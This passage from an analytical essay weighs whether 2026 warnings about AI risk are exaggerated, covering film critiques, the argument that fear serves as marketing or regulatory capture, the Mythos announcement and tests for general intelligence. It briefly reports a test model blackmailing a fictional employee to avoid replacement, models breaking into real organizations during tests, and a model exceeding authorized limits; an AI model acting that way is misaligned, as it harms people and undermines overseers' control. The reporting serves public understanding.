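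Other critics accused Roher of false balance, or treating two positions as equally sound when the evidence or the speakers' interests should count against one of them. They disagreed about which side he had favored. The reviewer in TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) thought he gave too much credit to company heads, who have an enormous financial stake in persuading everyone to adopt AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, thought he gave too much credit to the people predicting doom. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, she objects to his putting Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, beside Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction. Mowshowitz observes with some amusement that people who call the film propaganda can't agree on what it is propaganda for. A film can be unfair to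 both sides, so complaints from both don't prove that it is fair, though filmmakers often treat them as proof.

The optimistic interviews disappointed critics of very different views. A review in the film trade publication Screen Daily (2026) called the case made by Verdon and others "a facile sales pitch" that assumes people will use the technology well. Mowshowitz heard almost nothing from them except that technology had been good before and so would be good again. He concludes that the side that sees nothing to worry about has no good arguments. That goes too far, because Roher had sought out people who would cheer him up. Mowshowitz himself mentions the economist Robin Hanson's point that there are better arguments that the risk is low, though nobody in the film seems to have made them. One such argument is that technology spreads too slowly for a sudden takeover.

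Bender doubts that the machines people fear are coming at all, and she could have made that argument. But in Mowshowitz's account, she and Gebru appear in the third group, among the worries about faked videos and water, after some people have warned of catastrophe and optimists have answered with promises. A viewer could leave thinking that Bender was only adding more fears to the list, when she is also one of the best-known skeptics of the predicted catastrophe. If at least one informed skeptic should get to explain why she disagrees, this is a serious fault.

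Some viewers found the film unconvincing. One Rotten Tomatoes commenter was "pretty sure there is nothing to fear about AI", and another complained of "a lot of dramatic music and very little insight". Others called the film hopeful, and one said he was worried about the future. A commenter named Richard summed up the message as "apocalypse if you do and apocalypse if you don't". These comments show a range of reactions, but not how common each one was.

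Few of these critics say that the film makes AI look more dangerous than it is, so few of their complaints are charges of fear-mongering in the strict sense. TheWrap's reviewer wanted Roher to be more suspicious of the companies, which would have made the film more frightening. Screen Daily's reviewer called the film "toothless", which suggests that it was not too frightening. Tallerico wanted more about who would be left out of the benefits. Bender's objection to hype would apply even if Roher had interviewed only optimists.

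### Three disputed claims

Weiss-Blatt comes closest to making the strict charge. She writes that the filmmakers "chose fear-based framing over actual reporting" and that a basic fact-check would have shown three claims to be misleading or false. Readers can check these claims one at a time, as Burton did with Gore's.

The first is about an experiment at Anthropic in which a model blackmailed a fictional employee. Roher asks whether anyone taught the model to do that, and Ladish replies that it "learned to do that on its own". Weiss-Blatt says that the researchers put the model under heavy pressure, tried hundreds of prompts and set up the test so that blackmail would be the expected result. If she is right, Ladish's answer is defensible only in the narrow sense that the researchers didn't train the model to blackmail, and viewers needed to know about the pressure. Silverstein wrote that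 an AI system learned to blackmail a chief executive because it "feared it would be replaced", and Tallerico that one "decided to blackmail to keep itself alive". Neither mentions an experiment. The result would still merit a warning if described fully, but two attentive professionals got the impression of something more spontaneous and sinister than a test. On this point, the film did arouse more fear than its evidence supported.

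Weiss-Blatt is less convincing about the second claim. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, tells Roher that there is more regulation on selling a sandwich than on developing AI. She answers that this is false because existing laws on fraud, discrimination, privacy and much else cover AI. But those laws mostly govern what people do with a system, and Leahy was talking about building one. There is also no standard way to measure which activity has "more regulation". "False" is therefore too strong, although Leahy's claim is a slogan and Roher should have asked what he meant by it.

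The third is Hao's warning that data centers put people at risk of running out of drinking water. Weiss-Blatt notes that Hao had to correct a water figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. She also cites figures for Maricopa County in Arizona, where data centers used about 905 million gallons in a year, roughly 3 percent of the 29 billion that golf courses used. A small share of a county's water could still be too much for one dry town, so this doesn't refute Hao's claim, which she qualified with "potentially". But it suggests that viewers who hear only her will imagine a much bigger problem than most places have. Hao is a critic of the AI companies and was talking about a present harm, which a film can exaggerate as easily as it can exaggerate the risk of extinction.

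Weiss-Blatt's list omits the most frightening line in the film. Tallerico reports that Harris tells Roher he has friends working on AI risk who think "their kids won't see high school". Viewers can't find out who these friends are, how many there are or what they base this on. The line also presents disaster as expected rather than possible. Even by Hinton's estimate, most children now in kindergarten will reach high school. Harris may be repeating his friends' views accurately, but Roher could have asked him for a probability, and viewers who take the line as what experts generally think will be misinformed.

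Harris's role in the film is also larger than it looks. Weiss-Blatt says that the film places him between the two camps, but that Roher's narrative gradually becomes Harris's. His center had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, the group behind *Slaughterbots*, for work on AI policy and messaging. She also reports that the producers took up the subject after Harris approached them about generative AI and they watched his talk *The AI Dilemma*. None of this makes what he says untrue, but viewers who thought he was neutral deserved to know that he had helped prompt the film. He told the Associated Press that he hoped it would be "kind of like 'An Inconvenient Truth' or 'The Social Dilemma' for AI". Weiss-Blatt saw that comparison as a warning sign. It is more favorable than she allows, since Gore's main argument held up under a judge's scrutiny, but it also fits a film that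 makes several loose claims around a serious case.

Her other points matter less. She thinks Roher should have told viewers that Yudkowsky once wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and that Leahy has called for a 20-year pause in AI development. Knowing about these drastic proposals helps a viewer judge the men's temperament, but people can propose drastic remedies for real dangers. Her own article ends with a fear appeal, a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat. She warns that China "is racing ahead" while Western filmmakers make documentaries, and, without giving evidence, calls this "far more concerning than anything featured in this film".

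### The filmmakers' answers

Roher and Tyrell have mostly answered such criticism indirectly, by explaining what kind of film they set out to make. In an interview published shortly before the cinema release, they told Hoai-Tran Bui of the entertainment site Inverse that they wanted to explain AI to "the moms and dads of the world" who don't follow technology. Roher had earlier told the audience at Sundance that it was "really a film about my family". When the producers first asked him to make it, he told them "absolutely fucking not". Bui reports in *Could AI Make This Documentary?* that the production was planned to take one year but took three because the subject kept changing.

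This answers some of the complaints better than others. A frightened father doesn't have to sound like a professor, and the critic in the Los Angeles Times' *AI is crucial for us to understand* (2026), who disliked the storybook narration and busy animation, was partly asking for a different film. Mowshowitz defends the film better than its directors do. He argues that Roher is so open about being swayed by whoever is in front of him that viewers can see it happening and allow for it. His defense works for moods and arguments, which viewers can weigh for themselves, but not for the blackmail story, because viewers who haven't read about the experiment can't know what to allow for.

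Tyrell told Bui that he believes in the technology but not in the companies that make it. TheWrap's reviewer would presumably have liked more of that skepticism in the interviews with company heads. Even Mowshowitz, who liked the friendly approach, concedes that Roher didn't grill them. Mowshowitz thinks Roher lacked the technical knowledge to ask harder questions, but Roher could have asked Altman how much he stands to earn if people believe him without any technical knowledge.

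By October the directors' subject had become more alarming. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), a broadcast interview with Roher and Harris, followed a year of AI-driven hacks and other incidents. Roher said, "I'm really scared", and that he was struggling to compartmentalize what he had learned. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he had been frightening other people for effect. Harris described AI development as an arms race, and argued that the race changes once "the fear of all of us losing" outweighs each competitor's fear of losing to another.

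Harris is unusually frank about the purpose of fear. He thinks competitors keep racing because each is more afraid of the others than of the technology, so a greater shared fear could help them stop. This makes sense as strategy, and governments have sometimes reached agreements about weapons for similar reasons. But it gives someone in Harris's position a reason to want people more afraid regardless of the evidence, and therefore a reason to be especially careful with lines like the one about high school. The incidents show AI doing real damage, which supports some of the film's warnings. They are much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone's children, and they happened too late to show whether Roher had checked his facts.

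### Two other films from 2026

Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered at Sundance a day before *The AI Doc*, mostly leaves out future catastrophe. Veatch began the film after OpenAI invited her and other artists to try its video generator, Sora. The racist and sexist results horrified her, as did the company's lack of interest in them. She interviewed about three dozen people, many of them historians and philosophers, and traced AI back to the eugenicists who helped found modern statistics, by way of the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that launched the field. She also covers environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Muldowney and Bender praise the film for giving viewers time to think, though Bender is not quite a neutral judge because she is interviewed in it.

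Because the film covers history instead of making predictions, viewers can check more of its claims. Bui points out, for example, that it opens with a quotation attributed to the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci that he probably never wrote. It is harder to tell what the history is supposed to prove. Bui takes Veatch to be arguing that eugenics gave artificial intelligence "a rotten foundation". Viewers who learn this history may better understand why some engineers rank minds on a single scale, but they will learn little about whether a given system is biased today. They would have to test the system to find that out, as Veatch did with Sora.

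Veatch deliberately left out technology executives. She told Filmmaker Magazine that she "wouldn't trust a story that featured their voices", because their opinions already fill the newspapers. This is a reasonable answer to demands for equal time for company heads, but it works less well as a rule for a whole film, since Facebook fairly complained that *The Social Dilemma* had no current employees in it. Veatch's viewers have to go elsewhere to learn how the companies would respond. Roher did hear from almost everyone, but he questioned them too little.

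Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, which premiered at the Tribeca Festival in June, looks at the future of AI and takes its title from the people who doubt the warnings. Weitzman (2026), in *‘AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About’ Review*, calls the film "ominous" as well as enlightening, and says its scariest subject may be the people who built AI. Holt interviews scientists, programmers and entrepreneurs who have dramatically changed their minds about AI over the years. The first is Hinton, a mild 78-year-old shown enjoying nature before he explains that his main mission now is to warn people.

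Choosing people who have changed their minds is one of the most persuasive things a documentary maker can do. Hinton spent decades developing methods he now thinks might be dangerous, and that can't have been a pleasant conclusion to reach. Viewers are right to take his change of mind seriously. But Holt chose these people because they had changed their minds, so viewers can't tell from them how many equally qualified researchers looked at the same evidence and kept their views.

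## The argument that fear serves those who spread it

Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, but many who give the same warning run companies that sell it. Doubters suspect that they profit from the fear. Some think talk of world-ending power advertises the product and attracts investors. Others think it frightens governments into writing rules that shut out rivals.

Both arguments depend on three claims: the warnings bring in money or protection, the people giving the warnings share in that gain, and they give the warnings because of it. Some of these claims hold for some of the speakers, so *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) goes too far in calling every version of the story "clearly false".

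### Does fear sell AI?

*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that warnings about AI also advertise it, because AI that can wipe out civilization can surely handle a few work emails. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, wrote it while OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings. He argues that companies need to be selling the most powerful technology in history to justify so much capital, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could kill everyone. He accepts that the risk may be real. Coxon had insisted that the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt", and Serazio answers that it can help sales whether or not anyone intends it to.

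This makes his argument easier to defend but leaves little of the accusation. If sincere warnings help sales by accident, the sales are no evidence that anyone is exaggerating.

The same suspicion extends to critics who earn nothing from AI. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on and adds to the hype it attacks. Such critics accept the seller's claims about what the product can do, but conclude that people should fear it rather than buy it. In its introduction to an interview with Vinsel, Vice described talk of AI doom as what people tell you "when they're selling something".

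*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI products that can't do what their makers claim, gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. But people don't all express emotions in the same way, so software can't reliably read them from faces. A law that addressed Merkley's worry might ban the software at protests but leave employers free to use it on job applicants. It would also support the makers' claim that the software works. Senator Bernie Sanders, who warns of massive job losses from AI, has similarly absorbed the industry's own story about imminent transformation, according to an essay for the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars.

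But Merkley was wrong because of what psychologists know about faces, whether or not the makers liked what he said. Anyone who calls extinction warnings criti-hype still has to show that AI can't do what both the seller and the critic expect. Some critics of AI are also uneasy about the charge. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* argues that explaining everything as hype is "dangerously inadequate" while an AI job crisis is under way.

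Another version of the argument is that fear of the future distracts politicians from present harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which asked for more research whenever evidence of harm appeared. He points out that in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models that none of them observed. That September the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning, and months later she pushed to weaken the Act. The sequence is suggestive, but ordinary lobbying could have led her to do the same. Warning of extinction would also be a risky way to avoid regulation, since a politician who believes that a product might kill everyone has an obvious reason to regulate it.

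None of these writers shows that a frightening claim raises sales. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* comes closest, citing studies going back to the 1940s which found that people are more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their case, especially to educated or skeptical audiences. But admitting that a product has flaws is different from saying that it may end the world. When Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials, he found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. The companies offered to organize book clubs and write children's fan letters. So their paid advertising is mostly cheerful, though they may describe AI differently to investors.

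Revenue figures also don't settle whether the warnings help Anthropic's business. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that the company's annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. Reuters reported that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, about nine months later. The warnings grew louder in the second period and the growth rate was a little higher, but the products also improved greatly.

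Fear may even put off the general public. In a March 2026 NBC poll, 57 percent of respondents thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* suggests that executives' gloomy talk is partly to blame. A company that makes most of its money from businesses might not mind, if its customers' managers fear falling behind more than extinction. The argument that fear works as advertising is therefore plausible for investors and corporate customers but doubtful for everyone else, and it is unproven in both cases.

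### The Mythos announcement

The best test of the argument so far came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported a "striking leap" in many test scores. The company gave access to a small group of organizations, including Apple and Amazon, and said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, some in every major operating system and web browser.

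Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". In Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compares it to telling people "We have built a bomb" and then selling them a shelter for $100 million. Soon afterwards, OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to it too, which made it hard for Altman to maintain that restricting access was only a sales trick.

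Others thought the danger was real and that Anthropic was also promoting itself. The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology. He said the world had to take the cyber threat seriously, but that Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics". Alex Stamos of the startup Corridor acknowledged the threat from AI agents that hack, but made fun of the company's "marketing schtick". The security experts in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* agreed that the model's abilities mattered, though not all accepted the most alarming claims.

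Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was harsher. NewsX quotes him calling the reaction "BS from self-delusion" and arguing that smaller, cheaper models could probably do similar things. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport compared the model's score of 83.1 percent on a cybersecurity benchmark with 66.6 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and thought this was solid incremental progress. The improvement looks more impressive when measured by the failure rate, which fell by half, from about 33 percent to 17.

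Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, first praised Anthropic's restraint but then decided that "we were played". He says in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement was overblown* that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, in a simplified set-up. If those models were shown where to look, the set-up left out much of the work.

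Outsiders could check little of this in April because Anthropic had kept the model private. In May METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that an early version succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, compared with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR had too few long tasks to give a more precise figure, and it was measuring general ability rather than skill at breaking into computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported the same month that AI was improving at that skill faster than the earlier trend. In July Anthropic disclosed that a later version, Mythos 5, and two other models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests.

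Those who dismissed the danger altogether were therefore wrong, and Anthropic was right to be careful with the model. Critics can still reasonably argue that the model was a smaller advance than the announcement led people to think.

Anthropic then gave them more grounds for suspicion on 9 June, when it released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model open to the general public. Fortune (2026) noted that the release came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. Better safeguards or the planned listing could explain the change of policy. Marcus's earlier post, *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a friend who thought it impossible to separate real concern from marketing and concluded that governments should oversee these decisions.

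### Does fear keep out rivals?

Sacks had made a more serious accusation six months before Mythos. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature", as 404 Media reported. Sacks replied that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. For example, if every developer had to pay $10 million for a safety test, a large company could easily afford it, but a startup might have to close. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

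The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack "perplexing". Amodei gave a fuller answer a week after the accusation. He said that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols but exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers, and that the company had given up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled firms.

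The exemption is a strong reply because it covers the companies that Sacks said he was defending. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) notes that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back the law, which is also odd if the law favored big companies. Amodei's point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic earns money from startups that build on its models but not from those that build competing ones. And a law that requires developers to publish safety protocols places little extra burden on a company that already publishes its own.

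Anthropic's other proposals are easier to suspect of self-interest. In July 2026 Amodei denied wanting to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Capital Brief reports that he instead wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models and a government crackdown on distillation, in which a developer uses a leading company's model to train a new one. The testing may well be justified, but the crackdown would also protect Anthropic from cheap imitations of its products. In September Amodei called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down also agree to compete less, which deserves scrutiny even when the safety reasons are good.

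The argument also has a left-wing version. In *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, Ahmadzai (2026) argues that corporations are staging a panic to invite rules that protect existing power rather than the public. Ahmadzai therefore fears that the warnings will lead to the wrong kind of regulation, whereas Sacks fears too much of it.

Warnings about AI risk have so far produced little binding federal regulation. The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. If the companies spread fear to get federal rules against their rivals, they have had little success. But an unenforceable promise does suit a company that wants to look responsible without giving anything up.

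### Warners with less to gain

Many of the people who warn about AI have no company to promote. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

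These people have interests of their own. An academic may get more grants and invitations when her field seems important, and a whistleblower gets attention. But they don't profit from AI sales as the companies do, and few people would risk $2 million for publicity.

Even the company heads are hard to dismiss as insincere. Alexander found that Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013. Amodei wasn't working in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, so he can't have invented the worry to sell their products. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he hoped competing organizations could cooperate on safety.

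But money can influence the industry's views even when its leaders are sincere. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to start AI companies, and probably better at persuading investors to fund them. The industry may have ended up with leaders who honestly believe AI has enormous powers and dangers because people with more modest expectations never raised the money. This explains the leaders' warnings better than a plot does, and it still gives the public a reason not to take their word for it.

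An AI company can profit from a true warning, as a smoke alarm company can, but the profit is a reason to give its warnings less weight. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and then its maker warns that it is. If the maker would give this warning for 90 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of safe ones, she should raise her estimate to 25 percent. If it would give the warning equally often for both, she has learned nothing and should stay at 10 percent. She should lower her estimate only if the maker is more likely to warn about a safe model than a dangerous one, which a profit motive rarely causes.

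### What the companies gave up in 2026

Companies lose little by issuing warnings, so it helps to look at what else they were willing to lose. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped further work on its most capable models, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Delays like these are expensive when companies are racing each other. Employees who signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* supported a cause that could reduce the value of their own shares.

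Marketing alone is a poor explanation for the pauses. A more ordinary one is that they followed incidents in which the companies' own agents had attacked or probed other people's computers. A carmaker that recalls a model with faulty brakes may be thinking mainly of lawsuits, but it must at least believe the brakes are faulty. Similarly, the pauses are good evidence that the companies think their systems can do serious damage, but much weaker evidence that they expect extinction.

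The companies also decided for themselves when to stop and when to start again. In February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. That exception leaves the pledge with little force in a close race. The new caution did not put off investors either. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

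### The interests of doubters, campaigners and filmmakers

The people who dismiss the warnings have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Musk publicly sided with Sacks in the quarrel while running a rival AI company. On the other side, the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, in which his firm had invested. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Altman has been on both sides, having signed the 2023 extinction statement and criticized Anthropic's marketing.

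The AI industry also funds opposition to regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) mentions several new super PACs formed to elect legislators inclined to avoid regulating AI. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Companies facing new rules have usually played down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did, and Kayser-Bril observes that even the nuclear industry never tried to promote itself by emphasizing catastrophe. Judged by motive alone, a funder of these committees who calls the danger small deserves at least as much suspicion as a chief executive who calls it large. The funder could still be right, for the same reason that Amodei could be.

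Campaign groups depend on donors, and donors give more readily to prevent a disaster than a nuisance. A writer in UnHerd argues that organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, are the biggest sponsors of the idea that AI will soon bring about a transformation, ahead of AI companies' marketing departments. That weakens the claim of a corporate plot, but it means that nonprofits warning about AI aren't disinterested sources either.

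Fear of extinction doesn't seem to be an easy way to win public support, though. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to demand action on AI, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Warnings about jobs and children did best. A campaigner who cared only about popularity would stop talking about extinction, so those who continue probably believe what they say. They may also be speaking to a few rich donors, whose reactions a survey of the public would not capture.

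Filmmakers need an audience, and a frightening trailer may attract one, although *The AI Doc* sold few tickets. Muldowney and Bender cite a Variety report that publicity teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were impressed with the film, and take this as a sign that it has little credibility. Their conclusion doesn't follow, because a company can like an accurate film. But the report supports part of Vinsel's idea, because a film can frighten its audience about AI without upsetting the people who sell it. Muldowney and Bender also have a stake in the argument, since they write a newsletter about AI hype and would have less to write about if the companies stopped exaggerating.

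## The argument that current systems are far from general intelligence

A warner with nothing to gain can still be wrong, and many doubters never ask about motives. They look at what AI does today and conclude that nobody is close to building the machine in the warnings. Spelled out, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Current systems are far from AGI.
2. Only AGI could cause a catastrophe.
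3. A distant danger needs no warning now.
4. So the warnings are exaggerated.

Some experts think AGI is far off but still take warnings about AI risk seriously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Of these, 42 percent agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", but 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19 percent must therefore have agreed with both statements, which makes sense only if something short of AGI could be catastrophic. The figures predate the models of 2026 and are rough, since only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

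The argument also uses "far" to mean a gap in ability in its first premise and a length of time in its third. A system might lack half of what AGI needs and be two years away because engineers are filling the gaps quickly, or it might lack one thing and be thirty years away because nobody knows how to build that thing.

### Three tests for AGI

How far current systems fall short of general intelligence depends on the test. The most detailed test comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The test covers ten abilities, drawn from a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of ability tests, and weights them equally. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57 percent.

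GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 7 out of 10 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, but zero for storing long-term memories. One memory question requires the model to recall the ending of a draft novel it saw the day before. Developers get around this limitation by having the model reread huge amounts of text as it works. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because it uses a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another.

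The total score is less informative than the ten scores behind it. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90 percent on speed and no lasting memory would still get nine points for speed, and doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues had conceded much the same point, and recommend publishing all ten scores.

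The test also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so a model that solved every open problem in the subject would get no more. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition leaves out autonomous agency, the ability to act without supervision. The omission may be reasonable in a definition of intelligence, but it makes the score a poor guide to how dangerous a system is.

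The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs tests of reasoning, instead defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the test the foundation released in March 2026, a set of dozens of small video games played on a grid of colored squares. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning.

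The foundation scores each level by dividing the moves a fairly good human took by the moves the AI took and squaring the result. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the easy first level is worth a fifteenth of the total, so an AI that finished only the first level of every game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7 percent.

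In March the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. The foundation reported that humans could solve 100 percent of the games, by which it meant that at least two of the ten people who tried each game had finished it. A typical person playing all of them would probably have scored well below 100 percent, though still far above Opus 4.6.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, sets the most demanding standard. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human. A system that beat nearly every programmer, chemist and lawyer would still fail if good speech therapists remained better at more than 10 percent of their non-physical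 tasks, such as planning treatment.

The Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. News reports tend to quote only the 2050 date. After accounting for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the panel's forecast reaches a 50 percent chance closer to 2057.

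The question also asked what the panel would agree on, which isn't quite the same as what will exist. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute had already revised a report on an earlier survey after a critic objected to its handling of a similar question. Even so, if this is what "AGI" means, the first premise is respectable, since many informed people think it is decades away.

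### Reasons to think AGI is still far off

Yann LeCun, who dismissed the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos, argued again in November 2026 that current systems are far from general intelligence. Anthropic had announced that one of its mathematicians and its model Claude had together proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports LeCun's reply that there are still no cars that can drive themselves everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

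This is a good answer to Musk, since a system that can't learn to drive as quickly as a teenager lacks something a superintelligence ought to have. One commenter replied that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training. LeCun's own figures support this reply. According to *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, LeCun estimates that a child takes in roughly 100 terabytes of visual data by the age of four, compared with about 60 terabytes of text for a large language model. If so, a learner driver has far more experience of the physical world than any chatbot has had.

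The figures support LeCun's wider point that text leaves out much of what people know. But an inability to drive or do housework counts for little in two of the three tests, since Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and the Forecasting Research Institute excludes physical work. It is even less reassuring about danger, because a system with these limits may still be very good at breaking into computers.

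The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in September that Gary Marcus also disputed that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. His position was consistent with the definition of AGI he wrote with Hendrycks and others, which requires full marks in all ten abilities. Under that definition, excelling at mathematics and puzzles would not be enough.

Reliability is a better argument for the doubters than driving. METR estimated that an early version of Mythos could succeed half the time on tasks of at least 16 hours. For an 80 percent success rate, the task length dropped to 3 hours and 6 minutes. The shorter figure matters much more to an employer who needs dependable work. If a project has ten stages of about three hours each, and the model has an 80 percent chance of getting each one right, the whole project has about an 11 percent chance of success when nobody checks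 the work along the way.

There is also evidence that AI does worse on vague tasks. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and people who have already answered a question may be hard to please, though they are also well placed to notice a bad answer. The study suggests that writing and running the code had become easier for AI than judging what was worth finding out.

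Newer models haven't removed this unevenness. In *AI #197*, a newsletter from early December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model and finds it more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. He is one user with his own habits, but he expects AI to become extremely dangerous, so he has no obvious reason to play down its progress.

### What happened to the gap in 2026

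In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, less than six months after the best model had scored 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports this score for the standard setup, which treats every company's model alike. Astra scored 99.9 percent in a second setup, which let it use OpenAI's own system for keeping its reasoning from one move to the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including the site's own, had compared the 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken the test in the standard setup. Sol's score should instead be compared with Astra's 62.7 percent.

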